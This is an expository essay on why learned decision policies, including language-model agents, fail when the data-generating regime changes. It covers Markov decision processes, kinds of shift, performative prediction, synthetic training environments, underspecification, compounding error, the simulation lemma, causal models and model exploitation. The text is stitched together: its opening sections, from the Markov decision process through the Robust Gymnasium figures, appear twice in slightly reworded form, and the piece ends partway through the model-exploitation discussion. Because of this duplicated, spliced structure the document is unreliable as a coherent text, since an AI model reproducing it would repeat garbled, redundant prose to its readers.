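# Why learned decision policies fail when the regime changes, and what training on synthetic environments does about it

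## Policies, regimes and synthetic environments

A learned decision policy is a rule for acting that a computer has fitted to past data or simulated experience. Trading strategies, robot controllers and language models that operate software for a user can all be learned policies. Developers usually test a policy on data from the same source as its training data. If that source later changes, the policy often does much worse than it did in the test. One common response is to train on artificial experience, which developers can produce in bulk and vary as they like. Whether this helps depends on what changed, where the content of the artificial experience came from, and which test the developers ran.

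### The Markov decision process

The standard model of how a policy makes decisions is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. For example, a baker might decide every evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. The *state* is whatever matters about the situation, such as the day of the week and the number of loaves left over. The *action* is the number of loaves to bake. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and here they depend mostly on how many customers turn up. The *reward* is the day's takings minus the cost of ingredients. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

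The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The total to maximise, called the return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 per day, a pound received after thirty days counts for about 74 pence. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Bake 80 on weekdays and 120 on Saturdays, less whatever is left over" is a policy. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

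Often the policy cannot observe the state directly. A baker who sells out by noon knows how many loaves were sold, but not how many more people wanted one. The partially observable version of the model therefore adds an observation function, and the policy acts on the history of its observations and actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines environments for language-model agents this way. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state even though the output may show nothing informative.

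### What can shift

A regime is a fixed process that generates starting situations, observations, consequences and rewards. It can contain variation. The bakery is busier on Saturdays than on Tuesdays every week of the year, but both days belong to the same regime. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene differs at every step, but no shift occurs unless the rule changes.

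They write one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors describe the state, the observation o, the choice of action, the next state and the reward. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states; after that, the state follows from the dynamics. The middle factor belongs to the policy and the machinery that executes it, and the other four belong to the regime. Wibowo and colleagues count a change in that machinery, such as coarser rounding of numbers, as a fifth source of shift. The table compares the bakery with a driving example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and a 30-by-30 grid in which Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to reach a target.

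| Part that shifts | Bakery | Self-driving car, after Kirk and colleagues | Grid, from Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Each week now begins with empty shelves | A different city | The agent starts on the right side, where it used to start at the bottom |
| Dynamics | A supermarket opens and fewer customers come | A different road surface | Obstacles that stood still now move |
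| Rewards | Flour doubles in price | A different journey to complete | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 where it cost 10, and reaching the target earns 1 where it earned 10 |
| Observations | A new till counts rolls as loaves | Different weather and light | The agent's view slips by one cell along both axes |

A policy can cope with one of these shifts and fail at another. In the grid, Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 400 episodes and introduced a single shift at episode 250, while the agents kept learning. Every shift lowered the average success rate of every algorithm, but the ranking of the shifts differed between algorithms. Of all the shifts, DQN recovered best from moving obstacles, while the same shift hurt PPO most.

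Wibowo and colleagues also tabulate results from an earlier benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, for a policy that could not learn after the change. A simulated running robot scored 5,751 under normal conditions. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901, and noise of the same nominal size on its actions, which they class as a change in dynamics, cut it to 3,790. Equal noise levels need not be equally severe, so I would not use these scores to rank the two disturbances. The scores do mean that calling a policy "robust" is incomplete without naming the disturbance.

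## Policies, regimes and synthetic environments

A learned decision policy is a rule for acting that a computer has fitted to past data or simulated experience. Trading strategies, robot controllers and language models that operate software for a user can all be learned policies. Before putting a policy to use, developers test it, usually on data from the same source as the training data. If that source later changes, the policy often does much worse than it did in the test. One common response is to train on artificial experience, which developers can produce in bulk and vary as they like. Whether this helps depends on what changed, what the artificial experience was based on, and which test the developers ran.

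### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a decision policy is the Markov decision process, developed in operations research in the 1950s. Suppose a baker decides each evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. The *state* is whatever matters about the situation, such as the day of the week and the loaves left over. The *action* is the number of loaves to bake. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and here they depend mostly on customer demand. The *reward* is the day's takings minus the cost of ingredients. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

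The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The total to maximise, called the return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 per day, a pound that arrives thirty days later counts for about 74 pence. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Bake 80 on weekdays and 120 on Saturdays, less whatever is left over" is a policy. Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

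Often the policy cannot observe the state directly. A baker who sells out by noon knows how many loaves sold, but not how many more people wanted one. The partially observable version of the model therefore adds an observation function, and the policy acts on its history of observations and actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define environments for language-model agents this way. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state even though the output may show nothing informative.

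### What can shift

A regime is the process that generates starting situations, observations, consequences and rewards, for as long as that process stays fixed. Conditions can vary widely within one regime, as when the bakery is busier on Saturdays than on Tuesdays all year round. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene differs at every step, but there is no shift unless the rule changes.

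They write one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors cover the state, the observation o, the choice of action, the next state and the reward. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of initial states; after that, the state follows from the dynamics. The middle factor belongs to the policy and the machinery that executes it, and the other four belong to the regime. Wibowo and colleagues count a change in that machinery, such as coarser rounding of numbers, as a fifth source of shift. The table compares the bakery with a driving example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and a 30-by-30 grid in which Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to reach a target.

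| Part that shifts | Bakery | Self-driving car, after Kirk and colleagues | Grid, from Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Each week now begins with empty shelves | A different city | The agent starts on the right side, where it used to start at the bottom |
| Dynamics | A supermarket opens and fewer customers come | A different road surface | Obstacles that stood still now move |
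| Rewards | Flour doubles in price | A different journey to complete | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 where it cost 10, and reaching the target earns 1 where it earned 10 |
| Observations | A new till counts rolls as loaves | Different weather and light | The agent's view slips by one cell along both axes |

A policy can cope with one of these and fail at another. In the grid, Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 400 episodes, introduced a single shift after episode 250, and let the agents keep learning. Every shift lowered every algorithm's average success rate. DQN recovered better from moving obstacles than from any other shift, but the same shift hurt PPO most.

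Wibowo and colleagues also tabulate results from an earlier benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, in which the policy did not train on the changed conditions. A simulated running robot scored 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901. Noise of the same nominal size on its actions, which they class as a change in dynamics, cut it to 3,790. Equal noise levels need not be equally severe, so the figures do not establish which kind of shift is more damaging. They do show that describing a policy as "robust" is incomplete without naming the disturbance.

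Researchers have not covered the four parts evenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 varied the starting state and only 19 varied the dynamics. They attribute this to rearranging the objects in a simulator being easier than building an adjustable physics engine.

A shift can also be undetectable from the policy's inputs. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera shows the true side. If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. A monitor that checked only the camera's output would detect no change until the agent moved.

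### How a shift arrives

Much of the vocabulary for the timing of regime changes comes from research on *concept drift*, which concerns models that predict or classify. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish four types of shift. A sudden shift replaces the old pattern at a definite moment, as the COVID-19 pandemic did with consumer behaviour. In a gradual shift, the old and new patterns alternate as the new one becomes more common. An incremental shift passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary, as in a slowly changing climate. A recurring shift brings back an earlier pattern, as holiday shopping does every year.

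*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) restates these patterns as changes in the process that generates the data. Under gradual drift, two processes coexist and each data point comes from one or the other. Under incremental drift, the parameters of a single process change slightly at every step. This affects testing because recent data already contains some examples of the final regime when the shift is gradual, but may contain none when it is incremental. A recurring regime, such as winter, is new only to a policy whose data never included it.

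The policy itself may cause the shift. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced this idea for predictive models. Traffic forecasts, for example, change where people drive, and share-price predictions lead to trades that move the price. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained model changes the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model in use is always fitted to conditions its predecessor produced.

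*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends this to policies, whose deployment can alter both rewards and dynamics. For instance, pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around self-driving cars. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a *stable* policy if the environment responds smoothly enough and the training objective includes a strong enough penalty term. A stable policy is the best response to the conditions it creates, but not necessarily the best policy available.

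Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy plays action A with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for A and ½ + εθ for B, where ε is a small positive number. If the policy always plays B, θ is zero and both actions give the same reward, so the policy is stable and earns ½ per step. Playing A a quarter of the time earns an average of ½ + ε/8. Training that treats the environment as fixed misses the extra ε/8, because B always looks at least as good as A.

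### Where synthetic environments get their information

A synthetic environment is any artificial source of training experience. Developers build synthetic environments because practice in the real system is slow, expensive or dangerous. These environments differ in where their content comes from, and that source limits what a policy can learn from them about a regime nobody has recorded.

In a *hand-written simulator*, people write the rules, such as the equations of motion in a robotics simulator. They draw on their knowledge of the system and on measurements of quantities such as mass and friction. The rules may hold well beyond recorded conditions if they capture the real mechanism, but the simulator leaves out whatever its writers did not think of or could not afford to build. Li and colleagues list cost and narrow coverage as the main drawbacks of building environments by hand.

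A *statistical model calibrated to history* has a form chosen by a modeller and parameters estimated from past records. An analyst might assume that daily share returns follow a bell curve, estimate its centre and width from ten years of prices, and then generate thousands of artificial decades of returns. Some of these will contain losses worse than any in the record. The assumed curve determines how often such losses occur and how a crash unfolds from day to day.

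*Procedural generation* uses a program to assemble many environments from templates and random choices. Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, builds each level from a random seed, so a developer can generate as many levels as training needs. The variety still comes from whoever wrote the generator. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) criticises procedural generators for virtual worlds on these grounds, because hand-designed templates and rules still constrain them. *Domain randomisation*, which varies a simulator's settings during training, has a similar limit because a person usually chooses which settings vary and by how much.

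A newer variant also generates the program. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 environments as working code backed by databases, for training agents that use software tools. Because code executes the rules, such an environment can track its state without relying on a network to predict it at every step.

*Learned generators* and *world models* draw on recorded data more directly. A generator is a fitted model that produces artificial data such as price paths or street scenes. A world model predicts the next observation, and often the reward, after an action, so a policy can train inside it. Both extrapolate where recordings are missing, and a policy may learn to gain reward from the resulting errors, a failure called *model exploitation*.

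A *language model playing the environment* is a text-based world model. Given a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, it writes the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained such a model on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, web search and Android phones. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses no data from the real test system. It relies on a language model's existing knowledge, plus tool specifications and an example trajectory in the prompt.

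Prompts give developers unusual control because they can ask for conditions that are rare or missing in the recordings. For example, one of the Qwen Team's instructions describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software installation should download normally and then fail. But the model still relies on its training for the details of what happens next, and these may be wrong in cases where it had little to learn from.

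### What each test can establish

Suppose the baker has two years of sales records and sets aside every fifth week. A policy fitted to the other weeks then earns nearly as much on the weeks set aside. This is useful, because it shows that the policy did not merely memorise particular days. Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* as the average return on training environments minus the average return on test environments, and here the gap is small. (A small gap alone is no recommendation, since a policy that acts at random will usually have one too.)

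But testing the policy on the weeks set aside only estimates what it would earn in weeks like those two years. If a supermarket then opens across the road, none of the weeks set aside includes a day of trading against it. Setting aside more weeks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of earnings without the supermarket. Held-out data is more informative when the change only affects how often familiar situations occur. For example, a baker who expects more days like Saturdays can check how the policy did on the Saturdays set aside. Held-out data is least informative when the same action in the same situation now leads to a different result.

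The same limit applies to generated environments. Kirk and colleagues note that testing on held-out random seeds, after training on all the others, checks for little beyond memorising, because the same generator produced both sets. Three tests therefore need separate names:

- A *within-regime test* uses fresh data from the regime that the training data came from.
- A *transfer test* takes a policy from a synthetic environment and runs it in the real system, with no deliberate change of regime.
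- A *regime-shift test* uses a regime absent both from the policy's training data and from the data behind its synthetic environment.

The label *out-of-distribution* means only that the test data comes from a different distribution than the training data, so it does not distinguish between the last two. Moving from a simulator to reality is out-of-distribution for the policy even if reality has not changed since the developers built the simulator. Kirk and colleagues treat this move as a classic generalisation problem.

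Suppose a software firm fits a simulator of customers to the bakery's two years of sales and trains an ordering policy inside it. The policy does well on new simulated weeks and on recorded weeks that the firm kept out of the whole process, so it passes the within-regime test. The baker then follows it for three months and earns about what the simulator predicted, so it also passes the transfer test. This is a real achievement, because it means the simulator's errors mattered little in practice. But the street, the prices and the competition stayed the same throughout, so the study contains no evidence about the supermarket.

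To test how the policy handles a regime change, the firm could try it on records from a shop where a competitor did open. The firm would have to keep those records out of both the simulator and the policy's training. Otherwise the policy would already have learned about the competitor from them, and good results would only show how it performs within a regime it was trained on.

In a similar real case, the Qwen Team trained agents inside their language world model and reported larger gains on outside benchmarks of tool use and web search than from training in real environments alone. These gains are evidence of transfer, but the benchmarks pose new tasks in the kinds of software that the recordings cover, so they don't show how the agents would fare if the software itself began to behave differently.

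## Theory: why a policy fitted to one regime fails in another

A very simple trading policy is enough to show how a good test result can become worthless. Suppose an asset moves up or down once a day and repeats the previous day's direction with probability p. The policy bets one unit every day that the direction will repeat. It wins one unit with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so it expects to earn

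p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

per day. At p = 0.6 this comes to +0.2. If p falls to 0.4, the same policy expects −0.2.

Over 250 trading days at p = 0.6, the policy's expected profit is 50 units, and in 19 years out of 20 the total would fall between about 20 and 80. A test on a fresh year from the old regime would almost certainly have shown a profit, and that result would have been valid for the old regime. After the fall in p, the policy's expected loss is 50 units a year.

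The change is also easy to miss. The asset rises on half of all days in both regimes, so the policy receives the same mix of inputs as before. Only the link between one day and the next has changed, and the right response is now to bet on reversal, which earns +0.2.

### The Lucas critique

One reason p might fall is that other people change what they do. Perhaps prices used to drift in one direction because most traders took a day or two to act on news. If enough funds start betting that the drift will continue, they buy on the first day, the price makes its whole move at once, and the drift disappears.

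The economist Robert Lucas made the general form of this argument in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare possible policies. Lucas pointed out that the equations in these models summarise how households and firms behave, and that this behaviour depends partly on the government's rules. If the government changes its rules, people change their behaviour, and the old equations stop holding. In his words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made similar arguments decades earlier, but Lucas used his to criticise the models that governments relied on.

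The best-known application is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government relied on this pattern and permanently raised inflation to create jobs, firms would come to expect the higher inflation and change their hiring decisions, so the jobs might not appear.

A second example is Fort Knox, the American gold depository, which nobody has ever robbed. Its records show no relation between spending on guards and the number of robberies, so a policy fitted to those records would dismiss the guards, even though their presence is why there were no robberies.

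Economists responded by trying to model what stays the same when the rules change. They proposed preferences, technology and resource limits, which they call *deep parameters*. Suppose the baker halves the price of leftover loaves at five o'clock on a few days each month, and the records show that each discount sells 30 extra loaves. A policy fitted to those records might offer the discount every day. Regular customers would then learn to wait until five, and sales at full price would fall. The figure of 30 depended on discounts being rare. How much bread a family eats, and how much it must save to make waiting worthwhile, may not depend on the baker's rule. A model built on those quantities could have predicted that customers would wait.

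Basing a model on "deep" quantities such as preferences works only if those quantities are stable, and preferences can change. Another response is *robust control*, cited in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which accepts that the model will be wrong and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of a set of possible errors. Someone must still decide how large those errors might be.

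The critique is also limited to cases where people respond to the rules, as they do in markets and on roads full of other drivers. Ice on the road does not respond to a driving policy, and the supermarket across from the bakery may open regardless of what the baker does. The critique gives no estimate of how far or how fast a relation will change, which in the trading example determines whether the policy makes a smaller profit or a loss.

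### Underspecification

A policy can also fail because its training data didn't determine which cue it should rely on. Suppose a street market has come to the square outside the bakery every Saturday for two years. One policy bakes 120 loaves on Saturdays, and another bakes 120 on market days. They make identical decisions on every day in the records, so no test on those records can separate them. If the market moves to Sunday, the first policy will still bake the 120 loaves on Saturday.

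D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that score about equally on fresh data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict between the test score and the intended behaviour. An example of such a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that learned to rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks are informative in the training images, so the highest-scoring classifier has to use them, even though they will be absent when the classifier is used on patients a doctor has not yet examined. With underspecification, a predictor that relied on the right features would score just as well as the others, but the training procedure could not use the score to tell them apart.

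The clearest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person infects others at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. But the model predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 40% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. In practice, epidemiologists choose between the possible values using other evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

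To look for the same problem in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the standard test barely predicted which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

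But the drop from 76% to 20% happened to all 50 classifiers, so differences between seeds do not account for most of it. Underspecification explains the spread around the new average. The spread also depended on the type of shift and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the predictors that the procedure could return, so these figures may understate the ambiguity.

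A genetic study in the same paper bears more directly on how developers choose what to deploy. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different but closely correlated genetic markers. All of them performed similarly on British test data. Their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds, so picking the top scorer at home was little better than picking at random. (Choosing the best of many trials adds a further problem, because the winner's score is partly luck.)

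These experiments concern predictors, which do not act, but the same reasoning applies to any policies that earn the same return in training. This includes cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, where a policy stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Disagreement between policies can be more harmful than disagreement between predictors, because a single different action may lead the policies into different situations.

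### Uncertainty about the environment

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best policy for a new environment may behave in ways that would be pointless, or even counterproductive, in training. That policy may therefore not be among those that perform equally well in training, so the problem can go beyond underspecification.

In their example, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. With enough practice it reads every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

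The training data is compatible with many environments, and the policy starts each test in one of them without observing which. This makes the problem partially observable, even if the policy can see the full current state. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this problem, provided that the beliefs about possible environments are well founded. The best policy usually needs memory, since what has happened so far is evidence about which environment it is in. A policy without memory may need to randomize its actions.

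They demonstrated this with a guessing game. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category, losing one point for each wrong guess and continuing until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to name one category per picture and, when wrong, repeated the same wrong answer. Take a picture for which the evidence gives one category an 80% chance and another 20%:

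| Policy | Expected points lost |
|---|---|
| Always name the likelier category | 4.0 |
| Pick at random with the best fixed odds, two to one | 0.8 |
| Name the likelier category, then the other | 0.2 |

The algorithm already has the correct answer for every training picture, so the policy's first guess is always right and it never needs a second. The training reward therefore doesn't depend on what the policy would do after a wrong guess.

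In the trading example, memory would lower the training score. Consider a policy that looks at the last 25 days and bets on whichever was more common, repetition or reversal. The majority identifies the regime correctly about 85% of the time, so once the policy has 25 days of data from a regime, its expected profit is about +0.14 per day whether p is 0.6 or 0.4. The original policy's expected profit is +0.2 in one regime and −0.2 in the other. If p was 0.6 throughout training, the policy with memory earns 0.06 less per day, and training that maximises profit will not select it.

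A policy can also be optimal in most of the possible environments and still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the environments compatible with training and loses 199 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in that 99%, but its expected return is −1 per step. Tossing a coin between this action and doing nothing halves the expected loss. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which the best memoryless policy takes an action that is not optimal in any of the environments. For example, suppose there are two equally likely environments and two bets, each of which wins 1 in a different environment and loses 2 in the other. An agent that knew the environment would always take the winning bet, but without that knowledge it should decline both because each loses 0.5 on average.

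Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of video-game levels and penalised disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat the standard algorithm PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

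The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so this test stays within one regime. The theory extends to regime shifts only if the policy's prior beliefs gave some weight to the new regime. For example, a trader certain that p = 0.6 would attribute any run of reversals to bad luck.

### Compounding error

In the trading example, a losing bet does not affect the next day's odds, but in most control problems an error changes the situation the policy faces next. For example, a car might learn to drive by imitating recordings of a careful human. The human stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A small error takes the car towards the edge, where it has little to imitate and is more likely to make another error.

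Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. To see why, let the task last H steps, let every wrong action cost 1, and let the policy err with probability ε in situations that the human would have reached. In the worst case, a single error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. The chance that the first error happens at step t is at most ε, and the total cost from then on is H − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives

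expected cost ≤ εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200 steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. This growth cannot continue forever, since the cost never exceeds H. A policy that recovered immediately after each error would have an expected cost of only εH, which is 0.1 and 0.2 for the same two tasks.

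Whether errors compound depends on the system as well as the policy. If the baker makes too many loaves on Monday, the surplus is gone by Wednesday, and the total error stays close to εH. The quadratic bound describes systems in which mistakes lead to more mistakes. It applies even without a regime change, because the policy's own mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations. A regime change can add to the problem by raising ε or by putting the policy in an unfamiliar situation from the start. Test scores on human recordings don't capture these effects, because they measure the policy only in situations that the human reached.

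### The simulation lemma

How much a change in dynamics can cost has a precise upper limit, known as the *simulation lemma*. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 while studying how agents explore. It compares the value of one policy in two processes, which here are the old and the new regime. They must have the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference in next-state probabilities, added up over all next states. With discount factor γ, the original bound is

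|V_old − V_new| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The square in the last term is the counterpart of H² in the imitation bound, because 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula can overstate the damage enormously. It lets the two regimes diverge by a further ε_T at every step, even after they have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains. This leads to

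|V_old − V_new| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because some pairs of processes reach it exactly. For instance, a bakery that earns 1 every day is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. After a rent rise, it still earns 1 each day it is open, but has a 1% chance each day of closing for good. Moving 1% of the probability from "open" to "closed" makes ε_T = 0.02. This halves the bakery's value to about 50, the lowest the tight bound allows. The original formula would have allowed a loss of 99.

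Most changes do less harm than the bound permits. In the trading example, rescaled so that a correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0, the policy's value at γ = 0.99 drops from 60 to 40 when p falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The tight bound permits a drop of 96, and the original formula gives 2,000, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The actual loss is small because a reversal does not trap the trader in any state. The lemma is therefore a worst-case guarantee, and it offers little guidance when nobody can say how large ε_T will be, as is usual before a regime shift.

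Lobel and Parr also bound how much value is lost by keeping the old policy when a better one exists. The old policy was at least as good as any other in the old regime, so another policy can be better in the new regime only if the shift raised that policy's value, lowered the old policy's value, or both. Neither change can exceed the earlier bound, so the gap between the two policies is at most twice that bound. In the rescaled trading example, the value of betting on repetition fell by 20 and the value of betting on reversal rose by 20. Repetition had started 20 ahead, so a trader who keeps the old policy gives up 20.

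### Causal models

A policy could limit its losses when the regime changes by recognising the change and acting differently, as a driver slows down on hearing that the road is icy. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to do this for a wide enough range of shifts must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of intervening on one of them.

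A small example shows the need for causal knowledge. On days when a musician plays in the square, the square is crowded and the bakery sells more. The music may draw the crowd, or the musician may turn up when there is already a crowd. Both explanations fit the sales records equally well. If the council bans street music, the baker should cut production under the first explanation but keep it unchanged under the second, and no amount of the same records would show which explanation is correct.

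In Richens and Everitt's theorem, a shift is an intervention that sets or relabels the value of a variable, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and decides without further training. They show that if its decisions are optimal under every such shift, an observer could use the decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that influence the agent's reward.

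The trading example illustrates the proof. If the trader is told that tomorrow's move will be a forced reversal with probability q and ordinary otherwise, the chance of repetition becomes (1 − q)p, and the best bet switches when this equals ½. With p = 0.6, the switch comes at q = 1/6. An observer who knew nothing about the asset but saw the trader switch at q = 1/6 could infer that p = 0.6. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole causal model. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

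The assumptions matter for how far this reaches:

- The agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A small bet satisfies this. Ordinary Markov decision processes do not, so the theorem leaves out most robots and the baker with leftover loaves. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. Otherwise one fixed action would work everywhere, and the agent would need to know nothing.
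- The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, in all mixtures. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions for finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the expected reward.

The conclusion holds even without the assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred, because adapting without being told is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

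No algorithm can therefore guarantee good decisions under all of these shifts if the training data and the developers' assumptions about the environment together leave the causal structure undetermined. But few applications need that guarantee. A trader who only has to cope with p moving between 0.6 and 0.4 needs to know whether p is above or below ½, and can estimate that from a count of recent days. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have correspondingly less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent concerned only with its immediate reward can act optimally without having learned the environment's transition probabilities at all. A high score on a task where only immediate reward matters is therefore little evidence that the agent could adapt if those probabilities changed.

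## Theory: what training inside an imperfect model can and cannot add

A developer can fit a model only to records from a single regime, then train a policy on as much simulated experience as the computing budget allows. That experience adds no evidence about how the world behaves beyond what is in the records, and the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors. But developers can also build in knowledge that the records don't contain, which is the main reason to expect synthetic training to help after a regime change.

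### Model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let T and T′ be two sets of transition probabilities, such as a learned model and the real environment, and let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under T. The pair is exploitable if the developer could choose some policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

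A developer who preferred π because it did better in the model would then pick the policy that does worse in reality. The definition excludes errors that don't change the ranking of policies, so a model that overstates every policy's profit by half is harmless in this sense.

Suppose that in the baker's model an extra weekday loaf adds 10 pence to profit and an extra Saturday loaf adds 20 pence, while the true figures are 10 and 15. Baking more of either raises profit both in the model and in reality. But baking seven more weekday loaves and four fewer Saturday loaves lowers profit by 10 pence in the model and raises it by 10 pence in reality, so the old plan and the new one form a reversed pair.

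Each pair of figures is a *gradient*, a list of how fast the return changes as each part of the policy changes. When two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. This rule doesn't apply to gradients in exact proportion, such as 10 and 20 in the model and 5 and 10 in reality, because they point in the same direction.

The paper extends this argument to every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. For such functions, if the two gradients stay in positive proportion throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its action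 probabilities gives a policy that is also in the set. Such a set contains a reversed pair unless the two models rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best also contains an open set. The theorem doesn't apply to a shortlist of three policies, which contains no open set, so an imperfect model may rank all three correctly. The paper identifies no general conditions that guarantee a correct ranking.

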